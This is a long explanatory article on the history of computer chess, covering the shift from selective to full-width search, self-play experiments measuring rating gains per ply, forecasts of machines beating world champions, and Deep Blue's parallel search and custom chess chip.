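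They also wanted simpler code. Chess 3.6 had grown by small changes for years, and they complained of trouble even finding the evaluation function in the listing. They wrote Chess 4.0 from scratch, with the search and the evaluation in separate modules. Full-width search also made testing easier. When a selective program blunders, the cause may be any one of thousands of decisions to discard a move. In a full-width program, the cause is an error in evaluating a position, a punishment beyond the search depth, or a bug. Greenblatt considered debugging the most important influence on a program's strength, because one bad move usually loses the game.

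Chess 4.0 won the American championship in August 1973, a few months after the rewrite, with three wins and a draw. This is weak evidence that the rewrite helped, since its selective predecessor had also won the title. Its results against people are more informative. According to *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (Wall, 2020), it entered a tournament with 50 human players in January 1974 and scored 4½ points out of 6, for a performance rating of 1,736. A rating from six games is only rough, but this one is well above class C. In 1978 a later version, Chess 4.6, won an open tournament in Minnesota with five wins out of five, and by 1979 the Northwestern programs had won eight of the first ten American titles.

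### Making full-width search affordable

The formula for ideal alpha-beta gives a rough estimate of how much work selection saved. With 35 moves at every ply, a five-ply search must score at least 35³ + 35² − 1 = 44,099 final positions. With Mac Hack's widths, and leaving out the extra captures, the minimum is 15 × 9 × 7 + 15 × 9 − 1 = 1,079, which is about 41 times fewer. Since two more plies multiply the work of a full-width search by about 35, a selective program could look roughly two plies further ahead on the same computer. In practice it gained less, because ranking the moves took time that a full-width program could spend on searching. A faster computer could let a full-width program search those two extra plies, but it would not make a selective program search a move it had discarded.

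These figures assume good move ordering, which Chess 4.x achieved by combining iterative deepening with a transposition table. Iterative deepening also helped the program manage its time. The time needed to search to a fixed depth varies greatly between positions, so a program that always searched six plies might answer one move in seconds and run out of time on the next. With iterative deepening, the program searches repeatedly, one ply deeper each time, and plays the best move it has found when its time for the move runs out.

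A transposition table lets the program reuse results from earlier rounds. The program has to recognize a repeated position quickly, even if the moves came in a different order. The usual method, which Albert Zobrist published in 1970, assigns a random number to each of the 768 combinations of piece and square (12 kinds of piece, counting White's and Black's separately, on 64 squares). The program combines the numbers for all the pieces on the board with exclusive-or, an operation in which applying the same number twice cancels it out. When a knight moves, the program applies the number for its old square again, which removes it, and then applies the number for the new square. Further numbers record whose turn it is and details such as the right to castle. The program uses the result to look up the position in the table.

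Each entry records the position's score, whether that score is exact or only an upper or lower bound, the depth of the search that produced it, and the best move found. When the program reaches the position again and the earlier search went deep enough, it can reuse an exact score, or a bound if that is enough to end the search of that position. If the earlier search was too shallow, the program tries the stored move first. This is very common with iterative deepening, because each round returns to the positions of the previous round and searches them one ply deeper. The program then has a good first move to try throughout the tree, which lets alpha-beta skip most of the alternatives.

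Mac Hack used a transposition table but not iterative deepening. It was the first chess program to use such a table, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*. Slate and Atkin described the design of Chess 4.5 in detail, and many programmers copied it.

### Belle, Cray Blitz and Hitech

Chess 4.6 won the 1977 world computer championship on a general-purpose computer, the same model that Chess 4.7 used against Levy a year later. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, at Bell Laboratories, instead built a special-purpose machine called Belle. Its ten large circuit boards tracked and evaluated the position in hardware, and it examined about 160,000 positions a second.

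At the 1980 world championship in Linz, Belle tied for first place with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. In 1983 Belle became the first program to earn a US master's rating (2,200), and its builders received a $5,000 prize endowed by Edward Fredkin of MIT.

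Cray Blitz, by Robert Hyatt, Albert Gower and Harry Nelson, won the world title that year on a Cray X-MP supercomputer. It searched tens of thousands of positions a second, well below Belle's speed. It had begun as a selective program called Blitz, which discarded some of the moves in every position. By Marsland's account, the time this saved was often not worth the risk, and a faster computer allowed the programmers to search every move while keeping much of their time-consuming chess knowledge. In a description of the evaluation function, which held this knowledge, Hyatt wrote that it came directly from analysing the program's many games, and that some of its rules dealt with specific weaknesses the program had shown in tournaments.

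Hitech is the most telling case because its makers wanted to show the value of selective search. Hans Berliner and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it in 1985 with 64 special chips, one for each square of the board, and it searched about 175,000 positions a second. They intended to run a selective method called B\*, which gives every move a realistic value and an optimistic one. The search stops when one move's realistic value is at least as high as the optimistic values of all the others, which saves time when the choice is already clear. But Hitech played so well with ordinary alpha-beta search that, as Berliner and McConnell admit, the team soon moved away from its original plan. In 1986 Hitech shared first place at the world championship with Cray Blitz and two other programs, and by 1989 it had beaten a grandmaster.

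### Botvinnik's program

Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and former world champion, took the opposite course. From the 1960s he tried to program a computer to think like a master. His program, Pioneer, was meant to pick out targets on the board and find the paths by which pieces could attack or defend them. It would ignore all other moves, so its search tree would have been tiny even compared with Mac Hack's.

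Pioneer solved some composed positions but never competed with the leading programs. Greenblatt said of Botvinnik's work that "nothing too much came out of that". The project was never finished and could have failed for many reasons. Still, Botvinnik knew far more about chess than Slate, Atkin or Thompson, and his failure fits Dreyfus's claim that experts cannot write down their skill as rules. Meanwhile, Kaissa, from a different group in Moscow, won the first world computer championship in 1974.

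### The horizon effect and Levy's 1984 match

Berliner was the best-known critic of the standard design. He had been world correspondence chess champion before he went into computer science. He named the horizon effect, in which a program delays a loss until just after its search stops, in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973). He traced these errors to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search.

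ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. A white bishop on the edge of the board cannot escape Black's advancing pawns, and any human player can see that it is lost. An early program that looks about three plies ahead can make a pawn sacrifice that Black must answer. Those two plies push the capture of the bishop out of the search, so the program scores the position as if it had saved the bishop and lost only a pawn. On the next move, the pawn is gone and the bishop is still trapped, and the program may look for something else to sacrifice.

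Searching deeper makes this less frequent but doesn't remove the cause. Marsland still called it "an unresolved defect" in the early 1990s, in a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. But Berliner's criticism was incomplete as an argument for selective search, because programs like Mac Hack also stopped at a set depth and so had the same fault. It supported a different way of deciding when to stop, such as B\*, and not the plausible-move generators that Slate and Atkin had abandoned.

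David Levy, who had won his bet against the computers in 1978, showed how a strong player could exploit a program's limited search depth. He had extended the bet by five years rather than another ten because he could see how quickly programs were improving. In 1984, in the last match under the extension, he beat Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion, 4–0. He aimed for quiet positions in which nothing forced happened for a long time. Chessprogramming wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4* mentions his special preparation and calls his strategy probably the best way to exploit a very basic weakness of programs. Greenblatt explains that computers do well in open positions full of captures and threats but badly in closed ones, where the pieces block each other and a plan may take many moves to produce a result.

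The score exaggerates the difference between Levy and Cray Blitz. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Cray Blitz lost the second and third games because of hardware failures, so only the other two are useful for judging how well it played. But Levy won those two as well, and he was an International Master, not one of the world's leading players.

### Search versus knowledge

People who favoured search argued that depth could replace most of what a master knows. A program that searches far enough ahead will reach the capture of a threatened piece, so it needs no rule for recognising the threat. Those who favoured knowledge replied that this was an absurd way to play chess. Berliner and McConnell estimated that more than 99 per cent of the positions in a brute-force search were ones that no good player would ever consider. Human masters examine only a few dozen, and the critics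 expected brute-force programs to stop improving once each extra ply took too much computation.

Panelists at a 1984 computing conference in San Francisco still disagreed about when a computer would be unbeatable at chess. Monty Newborn, who organized the computer tournaments, said five years. Hyatt and Tony Scherzer, another programmer, said about the end of the century. Thompson called it inevitable "eventually", and Marsland, whose program Awit was selective, said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

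The tournament record favours search, though less clearly than a list of champions suggests. Chess 4.6, Belle and Cray Blitz won the three world championships from 1977 to 1983, and all three searched full-width, but they also ran on some of the fastest hardware in the field, and the events were very short. Game AI Forum's *4th World Computer Chess Championship* lists Awit with 4 points out of 5 in 1983, level with the runner-up, and Belle in sixth place with 3. Greenblatt refused to enter such events because he thought the results would be mostly random until programs had far fewer bugs.

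Ratings give a steadier picture of the whole field. In *Blitz Blasts Best*, Marsland estimated that the average program at the October 1984 American championship was rated above 1,850, higher than the performance rating Chess 4.0, the American champion, had achieved against people ten years earlier. The programmers' choices are also evidence. The teams behind Chess and Cray Blitz abandoned selective programs they had already written, and Hitech's makers set aside the selective method they had built the machine to run.

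They all kept using chess knowledge to score the positions at the end of a search, but no longer used it to decide which moves to search. A deeper search can often correct a scoring mistake, whereas a selection mistake removes a move from the search altogether. The record is therefore evidence against the selection rules that people managed to write in the 1960s and 1970s, but a better selective method might have won. Berliner and McConnell still thought in 1994 that one could have. In their tests, a version of Hitech running B\* did better than any earlier purely selective program, and they predicted that it would gain more from faster computers than brute-force search would. They also regretted that their group had not pursued both methods from the start.

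## How playing strength grew with computing power

Critics expected brute-force search to stall. Programmers could test this by making a chess program search one ply less or giving it half the time. Until the late 1990s, such tests suggested that every ply added about 200 rating points, with no clear limit. A much larger test in 2000 found that the gain was shrinking.

### From speed to depth to rating

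A faster computer plays better chess because it searches deeper. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by the effective branching factor, so depth rises with the logarithm of speed. If each ply also adds the same number of rating points, the rating rises with the logarithm of speed too. A program that gains 100 points by going from 1,000 to 2,000 positions a second would then have to reach 4,000 for the next 100 points and 8,000 for the 100 after that.

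In the late 1970s, Newborn compared various programs' tournament results with the number of positions each program searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. He suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds about 100 points to its rating.

To find the value of a ply from this rule, one only needs to know how many doublings a ply costs, which is log₂ b. Belle's builders, Condon and Thompson, assumed an effective branching factor of 5.5, a little below the 5.9 of ideal alpha-beta. That gives

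100 × log₂ 5.5 ≈ 100 × 2.46 = 246 points per ply

or about 250 in round figures. The weakness of Newborn's rule is that it compares different programs. The faster ones may also have had better evaluation functions or fewer bugs, and the rule credits all of that to speed.

### Playing a program against itself

Thompson got round this problem by having Belle play against copies of itself that searched to different depths. Both sides then had the same evaluation function and the same bugs. The Elo formula, turned round, converts the result into a rating difference. If the deeper version scores a fraction w of the points, it is stronger by

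D = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

The four-ply version of Belle scored 16 out of 20 against the three-ply version, which makes it about 241 rating points stronger. The five-ply version scored 14½ out of 20 against the four-ply version, a difference of 168 rating points.

In his first experiment, published in 1982, Thompson ran five such matches, from 4 plies against 3 up to 8 against 7. The average gain over the 100 games was 246 points per ply, exactly what Newborn's rule predicts. In the second, published with Condon in 1983, six versions searching from 4 to 9 plies all played each other, for a total of 300 games. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply, and Condon and Thompson remarked that ratings grew more slowly than predicted at the greater depths.

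Berliner's team ran a larger tournament in 1990 to compare the effects of search and knowledge. They entered Hitech and Lotech, the same program with much of its chess knowledge removed. Each played at six depths, from 4 to 9 plies, and all twelve versions met each other in 16-game matches. Hitech gained 195 rating points per extra ply and Lotech gained 232. If search can partly replace knowledge, Lotech should gain more, because a program that knows less has more to discover by looking ahead. But the difference is small, and the matches were short.

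*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists all the published experiments of this kind. Two of them varied thinking time or speed instead of depth.

| Year | Program | What varied | Games in total | Games per match | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3 to 8 plies | 100 | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | 4 to 9 plies | 300 | 20 | 217 per ply |
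| 1988 | TechMate | Thinking time | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
| 1990 | Hitech and Lotech | 4 to 9 plies | 1,056 | 16 | 195 and 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Number of processors | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3 to 9 plies | 120 | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3 to 9 plies | 480 | 80 | About 200 per ply |

In some of these experiments, the gains seemed to shrink at greater depth, but in others they did not. Zugzwang's gains showed no decline over nine successive doublings of speed, and The Turk's deeper versions won by increasing margins from 6 plies onwards.

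### Too few games

Heinz, then at MIT, thought none of these results could settle the question because the matches were too short. The standard error of a scoring rate w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n). When the five-ply Belle scored 72.5 per cent over 20 games, the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the 95 per cent range for its true scoring rate runs from about 53 to 92 per cent. The extra ply could therefore have added anywhere from 20 to 426 rating points. A decline from 250 points to 150 would be undetectable in matches this short, and Heinz estimated that detecting one would take at least 1,000 games per match.

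He then ran matches of that size between two copies of Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. In each match, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. The seven matches ranged from 6 plies against 5 to 12 against 11 and totalled 14,650 games. The copies played each opening twice, swapping colours. To check that the openings were fair, Heinz also had two copies that both searched eight plies play 2,500 games, in which White scored 51.4 per cent.

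| Plies | Games | Won by deeper copy | Drawn | Lost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
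| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain from each extra ply fell by half, from 169 points for the seventh to 84 for the twelfth. The 95 per cent ranges for the ninth and later plies lie entirely below those for the sixth and seventh, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The evidence is slightly stronger than these ranges suggest, because Heinz's formula treats every game as a win or a loss, which overstates the uncertainty when half the games are draws. He was less sure of the shape of the decline. His figures would also fit one constant gain up to eight plies and a smaller constant gain from there to twelve, though he considered that highly unlikely.

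The result comes from a single program, Fritz 6, and its search depths are not quite equivalent to Belle's. Heinz set the depth of the last round of iterative deepening but left the program's extensions and forward pruning on, so a nominal 12-ply search followed some lines deeper than 12 plies and cut others short.

### Why the gains shrink

The copy that searched deeper lost about as often at 12 plies as at 7, but it won less often because more games were drawn. A program that searches 11 plies ahead makes few mistakes that a 12-ply search can exploit, and a small advantage in chess is often not enough to win.

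Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes a limit that follows from this. If a program can draw a fraction d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, it scores at least d/2 per game. By the Elo formula, no opponent can then be rated more than 400 × log₁₀((1 − d/2)/(d/2)) points above it. The limit is about 510 points if the program can draw one game in ten, and about 190 if it can draw half its games. As programs improve and draw more often, they have less room to gain rating points, however much faster their computers become.

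Deeper searches keep changing the program's choice of move. Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and recorded each change. From 9 to 14 plies, each additional ply produced a new best move in about 15 to 17 per cent of the positions. Heinz found a similar rate, about 15 per cent, when he ran his own program, DarkThought, to 16 plies. These figures are compatible with shrinking gains in playing strength if many of the new moves are only slightly better than the old ones, or if either move leads to the same result.

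### From Belle to the world champion

In the early 1980s, Thompson later recalled, he made a rough calculation that a program would have to search 12 or 13 plies deep to compete for the world championship, though it might not win. Belle searched about eight full plies at the time, and he put its rating at probably 2,300.

The next table extrapolates Belle's rating from there using simple arithmetic, and is not a published forecast. The middle column adds a constant 200 points per ply, in line with the early experiments, and the last column adds the gains that Heinz measured with Fritz 6.

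| Depth in plies | Rating at 200 points a ply | Rating with Heinz's gains |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 9 | 2,500 | 2,418 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 2,530 |
| 11 | 2,900 | 2,631 |
| 12 | 3,100 | 2,715 |

Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851. If each extra ply kept adding the same number of points, Belle's successor would pass him at 11 plies and be far ahead at 12. If the gains shrank, it would be a strong grandmaster at 12 plies and would need two more to pass him, even if the gain stopped falling at 84 points per ply. Thompson's estimate lies between the two columns. He also remembered thinking that the curve must flatten somewhere, but that Belle was still on the steep part and he couldn't tell where it would flatten.

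At an effective branching factor of 5.5, searching the four extra plies would have multiplied the number of positions by 5.5⁴, or about 915. To do this in the same time, Belle would have had to speed up from 160,000 positions a second to about 146 million, which is not far below Deep Blue's speed. Deep Blue searched to an average depth of about 12 plies, so Thompson's calculation was a very good estimate of the depth required.

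The ratings in the table are much less reliable than the depths, because both columns rest on self-play. A copy that searches one ply deeper finds almost everything its opponent finds, and more. Both copies have the same gaps in their chess knowledge, so neither can exploit the other's, and depth decides nearly every game that isn't drawn. Human players, by contrast, overlook tactical tricks, which makes an extra ply very useful against them, but they can also steer the game towards closed positions where an extra ply doesn't help, as Levy did against Cray Blitz in 1984.

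Self-play exaggerates differences even when all the opponents are programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compares two ratings of Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest in the world for more than a decade. Stockfish gained 631 points between version 3 and version 13 in tests against its own earlier versions, but 379 on a public rating list, where it also played many other programs. If Belle's gains shrank in the same proportion, 200 points a ply would become 120. There are too few games against humans to work out the corresponding figure precisely. Regan puts the total from all the notable matches between people and computers over 40 years in the low hundreds.

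### Forecasts from the trend

Simon based his 1957 forecast on an impression of rapid progress. By the 1980s, forecasters had ratings for chess programs and could extrapolate the trend to estimate when a program would reach the world champion's rating.

A newsgroup post by a user called mclure, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (1981), reported that brute force might have "hit a brick wall" in playing strength and gave Thompson as the source. The report is second-hand, but it fits the slower growth that Thompson and Condon described in 1983. Programs soon passed any such limit, since Hitech beat a grandmaster before the end of the decade.

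David Levy made the best-known extrapolation in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). He extended the trend in chess programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 up to the world champion's level. According to a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), the trend would reach that level in 1994. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, three years later than forecast.

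The same discussion reports a survey from the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, which asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would beat the human world champion. Excluding those who answered "never", the mean answer was 2005, which was eight years too late. Hsu said 1994, Hyatt said 2000, and Levy said 2014. Levy's own chart gave 1994, which was closer to the actual date than most of the experts' answers, including his.

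Hyatt joined the discussion in 1993 and moved his estimate back to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years on the problem of isolated passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others. A person can usually tell which, but a program would have to search far deeper than any could manage, or apply a general rule that is often wrong. He expected Deep Blue to overwhelm masters and perhaps International Masters by tactics, but not Kasparov. Hyatt knew the weaknesses of chess programs well and was probably right about the pawns, but he underestimated how often a program could win without solving that problem.

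In 1990, as Regan recounts, Berliner's and Hsu's groups drew opposite conclusions about how much deeper search could achieve. After the tournament between Hitech and Lotech, Berliner's team wrote that searching deeper without adding knowledge would "not in any foreseeable time" produce chess at world championship level. Hsu and his colleagues predicted that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with extensions beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3,400. Their machine at the time, Deep Thought, was rated 2,552, so they were counting on large gains from every additional ply. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two forecasts, strong enough to beat the champion but far below 3,400.

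A chart that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1998 also suggests that deeper search brings diminishing gains. As Regan describes it, ratings rise in almost a straight line up to Deep Thought II, which is near 2,700 at 11 plies. Deep Blue is well below the line, between 2,700 and 2,750 at 13 plies. A gain of at most 50 points from two more plies would be a much sharper decline in returns than Heinz found, but Deep Blue played so few games that its rating on the chart could easily be off by a hundred points.

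After the 1997 match, Levy (1997) compared earlier predictions with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and one from the yearly improvement in ratings. He concluded that Deep Blue was one of the world's four strongest players, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

The trend lines came close partly because IBM paid for special chips. A chart of ratings by year reflects spending on record attempts as well as faster computers and better programs. Programs on off-the-shelf computers reached the same level a few years later. Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match with Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2002 and beat him 4–2 in 2006. Without IBM's project, the survey's mean forecast of 2005 might now look like the most accurate.

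### Hardware and software

Deep Fritz could do this because programs had improved along with computers. How much of the total progress came from each is disputed.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute the largest share of chess programs' improvement to hardware. (Neil Thompson is not the Thompson who built Belle.) They collected the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs, from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure, 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed, to plan their hardware. Computing power alone accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the rest to other causes, such as better algorithms.

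A line fitted to computing speed alone overstates the contribution of hardware, because software improved over the same period and the fit picks up both effects. The yearly figures show this. The programs' computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, which corresponds to 34 rating points at 242 points per tenfold increase. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so the fit leaves fewer than four points a year for software improvements over six decades. The combined effect of hardware and software may also explain why the relation looks straight over a hundred-millionfold increase in computing power, even though Heinz found shrinking gains within one program. Each new generation of programs made better use of its speed, which could have hidden the decline.

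In addition to the correlation, Thompson and colleagues point out that engineers ran experiments showing the benefit of more computing power before they paid for it. They concede that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on the computers fell.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimates that chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain. She calls the estimates very noisy. She argues mainly against an earlier claim by Levy and Newborn, who matched each ply of search that faster computers added between 1978 and 1989 with a 200-point rise in the rating of the best programs. If hardware explained the whole rise, programmers would have achieved almost nothing in eleven years. Grace finds that implausible because later versions of the program Rybka were about 200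 points stronger than the 2006 version on equivalent hardware.

One of Grace's examples shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of speed. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved its programs to new computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The programs gained 120 rating points on average. Grace used other comparisons to estimate how much of the gain came from the extra cores and the new operating system. That left between 0 and 30 points for the doubling of speed, compared with the 60 that chess programmers commonly quote.

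How much deeper a faster computer can search depends on its software. Good move ordering alone leaves the effective branching factor at about 6, but Regan describes two later methods that took it below 2. In late move reductions, the program searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. In null-move pruning, the program lets the losing side move twice in a row to test whether the position is already decided, and stops searching there if even that doesn't help. A computer a thousand times as fast searches just under four plies deeper with a branching factor of 6, and about ten plies deeper with a branching factor of 2.

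Both methods can miss things because they rely on a guess about which lines deserve a full search. They brought selection back into chess programs after full-width search had succeeded, although programs now usually give a poor-looking move a shallow search instead of skipping it. Stockfish and its rivals therefore fit the definition of brute-force search less well than Belle did. The gains in playing strength have outweighed the misses. In a 2014 test that Regan cites, a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast.

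In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, Hippke ran Stockfish 8 at much lower speeds to find how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, and its evaluation function did not yet use a neural network. Its rating was about 3,400 on a 2020 computer and still about 3,000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer of 1997. It dropped to Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, which was available in 1994. With the right program, a home computer could have played as well as Deep Blue three years before Deep Blue's victory.

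Hippke repeated the test in 2021 by having Stockfish 8 play copies of itself that had half the thinking time, repeatedly halving the time, and adding up the rating losses. The result was similar. Self-play tends to exaggerate such losses, so the program may have been stronger on the old computers than these figures suggest. Its rating comes from games against other programs, so any comparison with Kasparov's is approximate.

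In another test, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer became about eight times as fast in those eight years. Running Stockfish 3 at eight times the speed closed 189 points of the 379-point gap on the public rating list, or half. It needed 32 times the speed to match Stockfish 13. By this measure, better software contributed more than better hardware, adding the equivalent of five doublings in speed compared with three. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that the result would hold for slower ones.

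Over a longer period, hardware accounted for a smaller share of the gain in playing strength. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hippke ran it on a modern processor, let it search about 200 times as many positions per move, and had it play 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. It drew 18 and lost the rest. From that score, Hippke estimated that its rating had risen by 274 points to 2,689. Newborn's rule would have predicted a gain of about 760. The gap between the old program on the old computer and the new program on the new one was 1,215 points, so faster hardware accounted for 23 per cent of it. Some of the rest came from machine learning, because Stockfish had used a neural network in its evaluation function since version 12.

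Hippke attributes the smaller share to diminishing returns. Another program, Houdini 3, gained 303 points when it went from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move, 134 from 256,000 to 512,000, and 79 from about two million to four million. The first doublings of speed help any program most, so an old program that improves only through faster hardware falls further behind newer ones over time. Rebel 6 needed 16 million positions a move to match Stockfish 13 at 20,000. Rebel had searched about 90,000 on its original Pentium, and Stockfish 13 searching that many would beat Rebel searching 16 million.

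## Deep Blue and the 1997 match

In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on the chess machine that grew into Deep Blue. He built it around a refined version of Belle's move generator that fit on a single chip. Hsu writes that one of his early goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times as fast. By 1997 he and his colleagues at IBM had reached roughly that speed, but they no longer believed that speed alone was enough.

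### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

Hsu's machines became about 2,500 times as fast in eleven years.

| Machine | Years | Positions a second |
|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986–87 | 50,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988–91 | 700,000 |
| Deep Thought II | 1992–95 | 3 to 5 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | About 100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 126 million on average in the match |

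The 1996 speed comes from *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 article in *BYTE* magazine, and the 1997 speed comes from the team's own account (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). The first version had 256 chess chips according to the article and 216 according to the team.

Deep Thought was the first machine to play at grandmaster level. In November 1988 it beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament, and over 25 consecutive games its rating was above 2,650 on the American scale. These results won it the second Fredkin Prize, five years after Belle had won the first. The last Fredkin Prize, worth $100,000, was for beating the world champion.

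Hsu and Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Thought with him, joined IBM in 1989. That October, Kasparov played two games against their machine in New York and won both. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, used this defeat to work out how fast a machine would have to be to match him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's. He had also studied its games, which they thought might be worth another 200 points. At roughly 200 points a ply, closing a gap of 550 would take three more plies, and each ply required about six times the speed:

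700,000 × 6³ ≈ 151 million positions a second

They assumed that the gain per ply would stay constant, but Heinz's later experiment with Fritz makes this doubtful. The 1997 machine ran at close to this speed. They had planned a much faster one, with up to 1,024 chips searching about a billion positions a second.

The Deep Blue team had learned from Deep Thought II that faster search did not remove every weakness. They concluded that they would have to build long-range chess knowledge into the hardware, and that a machine should search more selectively at greater depth. In 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue entered the world computer championship in Hong Kong and lost to Fritz after a system failure.

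### How the machine divided a search

The 1997 machine was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer made of 30 linked workstations, or nodes. Each node controlled 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. One node also acted as master for the whole system.

Hsu describes how they shared a 12-ply search:

1. The master node searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand positions.
2. All 30 nodes took these positions and searched four plies further, also in software. The number of positions grew by another factor of a thousand, to about a million.
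3. The chips searched the last four plies from each of these positions, followed by quiescence search.

A chip is faster than software but can't be changed once it is made. The designers ran the first eight plies in software, so they could add complicated rules there with almost no loss of speed. The software handled less than 1 per cent of the positions but covered two thirds of the depth. In the 1995 design, a four-ply search on a chip took about a millisecond, during which the node processed earlier results and sent out new positions.

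Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so together they could in theory have searched about a billion. Hsu's figure of 200 million is the speed the machine could sustain, and the average in the match was lower, at about an eighth of the theoretical maximum. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors because the result for one move determines how much work the program can skip on the next. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

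### The chess chip

Each chip was a complete chess machine, with its own move generator, evaluation function and search control. According to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*, each chip had 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as the Pentium II, and ran at only 24 MHz. Because it did only chess, it could process a position in about ten clock cycles, while a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions.

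The move generator was a chessboard in silicon, an 8 × 8 array of logic circuits with one cell for each square. Each cell stored the piece on its square, and the wiring between cells followed the ways in which pieces move. To find a capture, the chip used two steps:

- Every piece of the side to move sent out signals along its lines of attack, and an empty square let signals from bishops, rooks and queens pass through. Cells holding enemy pieces detected the signals, and a circuit picked the most valuable piece under attack.
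- The cell of that piece then sent signals back along every line from which an attack could come. Cells holding pieces that could make the capture responded, and the circuit picked the least valuable of them.

If a pawn and a queen could both take an enemy rook, the chip would try the pawn first. This order usually suits alpha-beta search because capturing a valuable piece with a less valuable one often refutes the opponent's last move. A conventional program would waste time working out every capture just to select one, but the array worked them out for all 64 squares at once.

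The same wiring could find checks. The chip sent signals out from the attacking pieces and back from the enemy king, and a piece could give check from a square where the two sets of signals met.

### Chess knowledge in the evaluation function

The evaluation function took up even more of the chip. A fast part added up the most important terms in a single clock cycle. A slow part, which took 11 cycles, scored subtler features such as pawn structure, pinned pieces and control of squares. In a deep search, only about 15 per cent of positions needed the slow part, because the fast result was usually enough.

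The chip could recognize about 8,000 features of a position, by Campbell and colleagues' count, and the team set most of their values by hand. One example is a table of values called "rooks on files". A file is one of the eight columns of the board. A rook on a file without pawns can travel along it into the enemy position, while a rook behind its own pawn cannot, unless a capture will soon remove the pawn. The chip's slow evaluation scanned the board one file at a time, looked up values for what it found there, and added them to the score.

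If a rook is worth an extra 0.3 of a pawn on an open file and nothing extra on a blocked one (these values are invented), the machine will tend to move its rooks to open files, even when its search finds nothing to win there. Its program contains the bonus but no explanation of why open files are good.

The second game of the 1997 match shows why such knowledge matters. By move 25, Deep Blue had put both rooks on the same file behind one of its own pawns. It could have opened the file at any time by capturing with that pawn, but it waited until move 36, and a rook later entered Kasparov's position along it. The delay was 22 plies, much longer than the depth of the regular search, so Deep Blue probably put the rooks there because of its evaluation function rather than because it had calculated what would follow.

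Other features combined several scores. Before the king castled, the chip scored the king's safety on the left, on the right and in the centre, taking account of nearby pawns and attacking pieces. It then weighted the three scores by how easily the king could reach each place.

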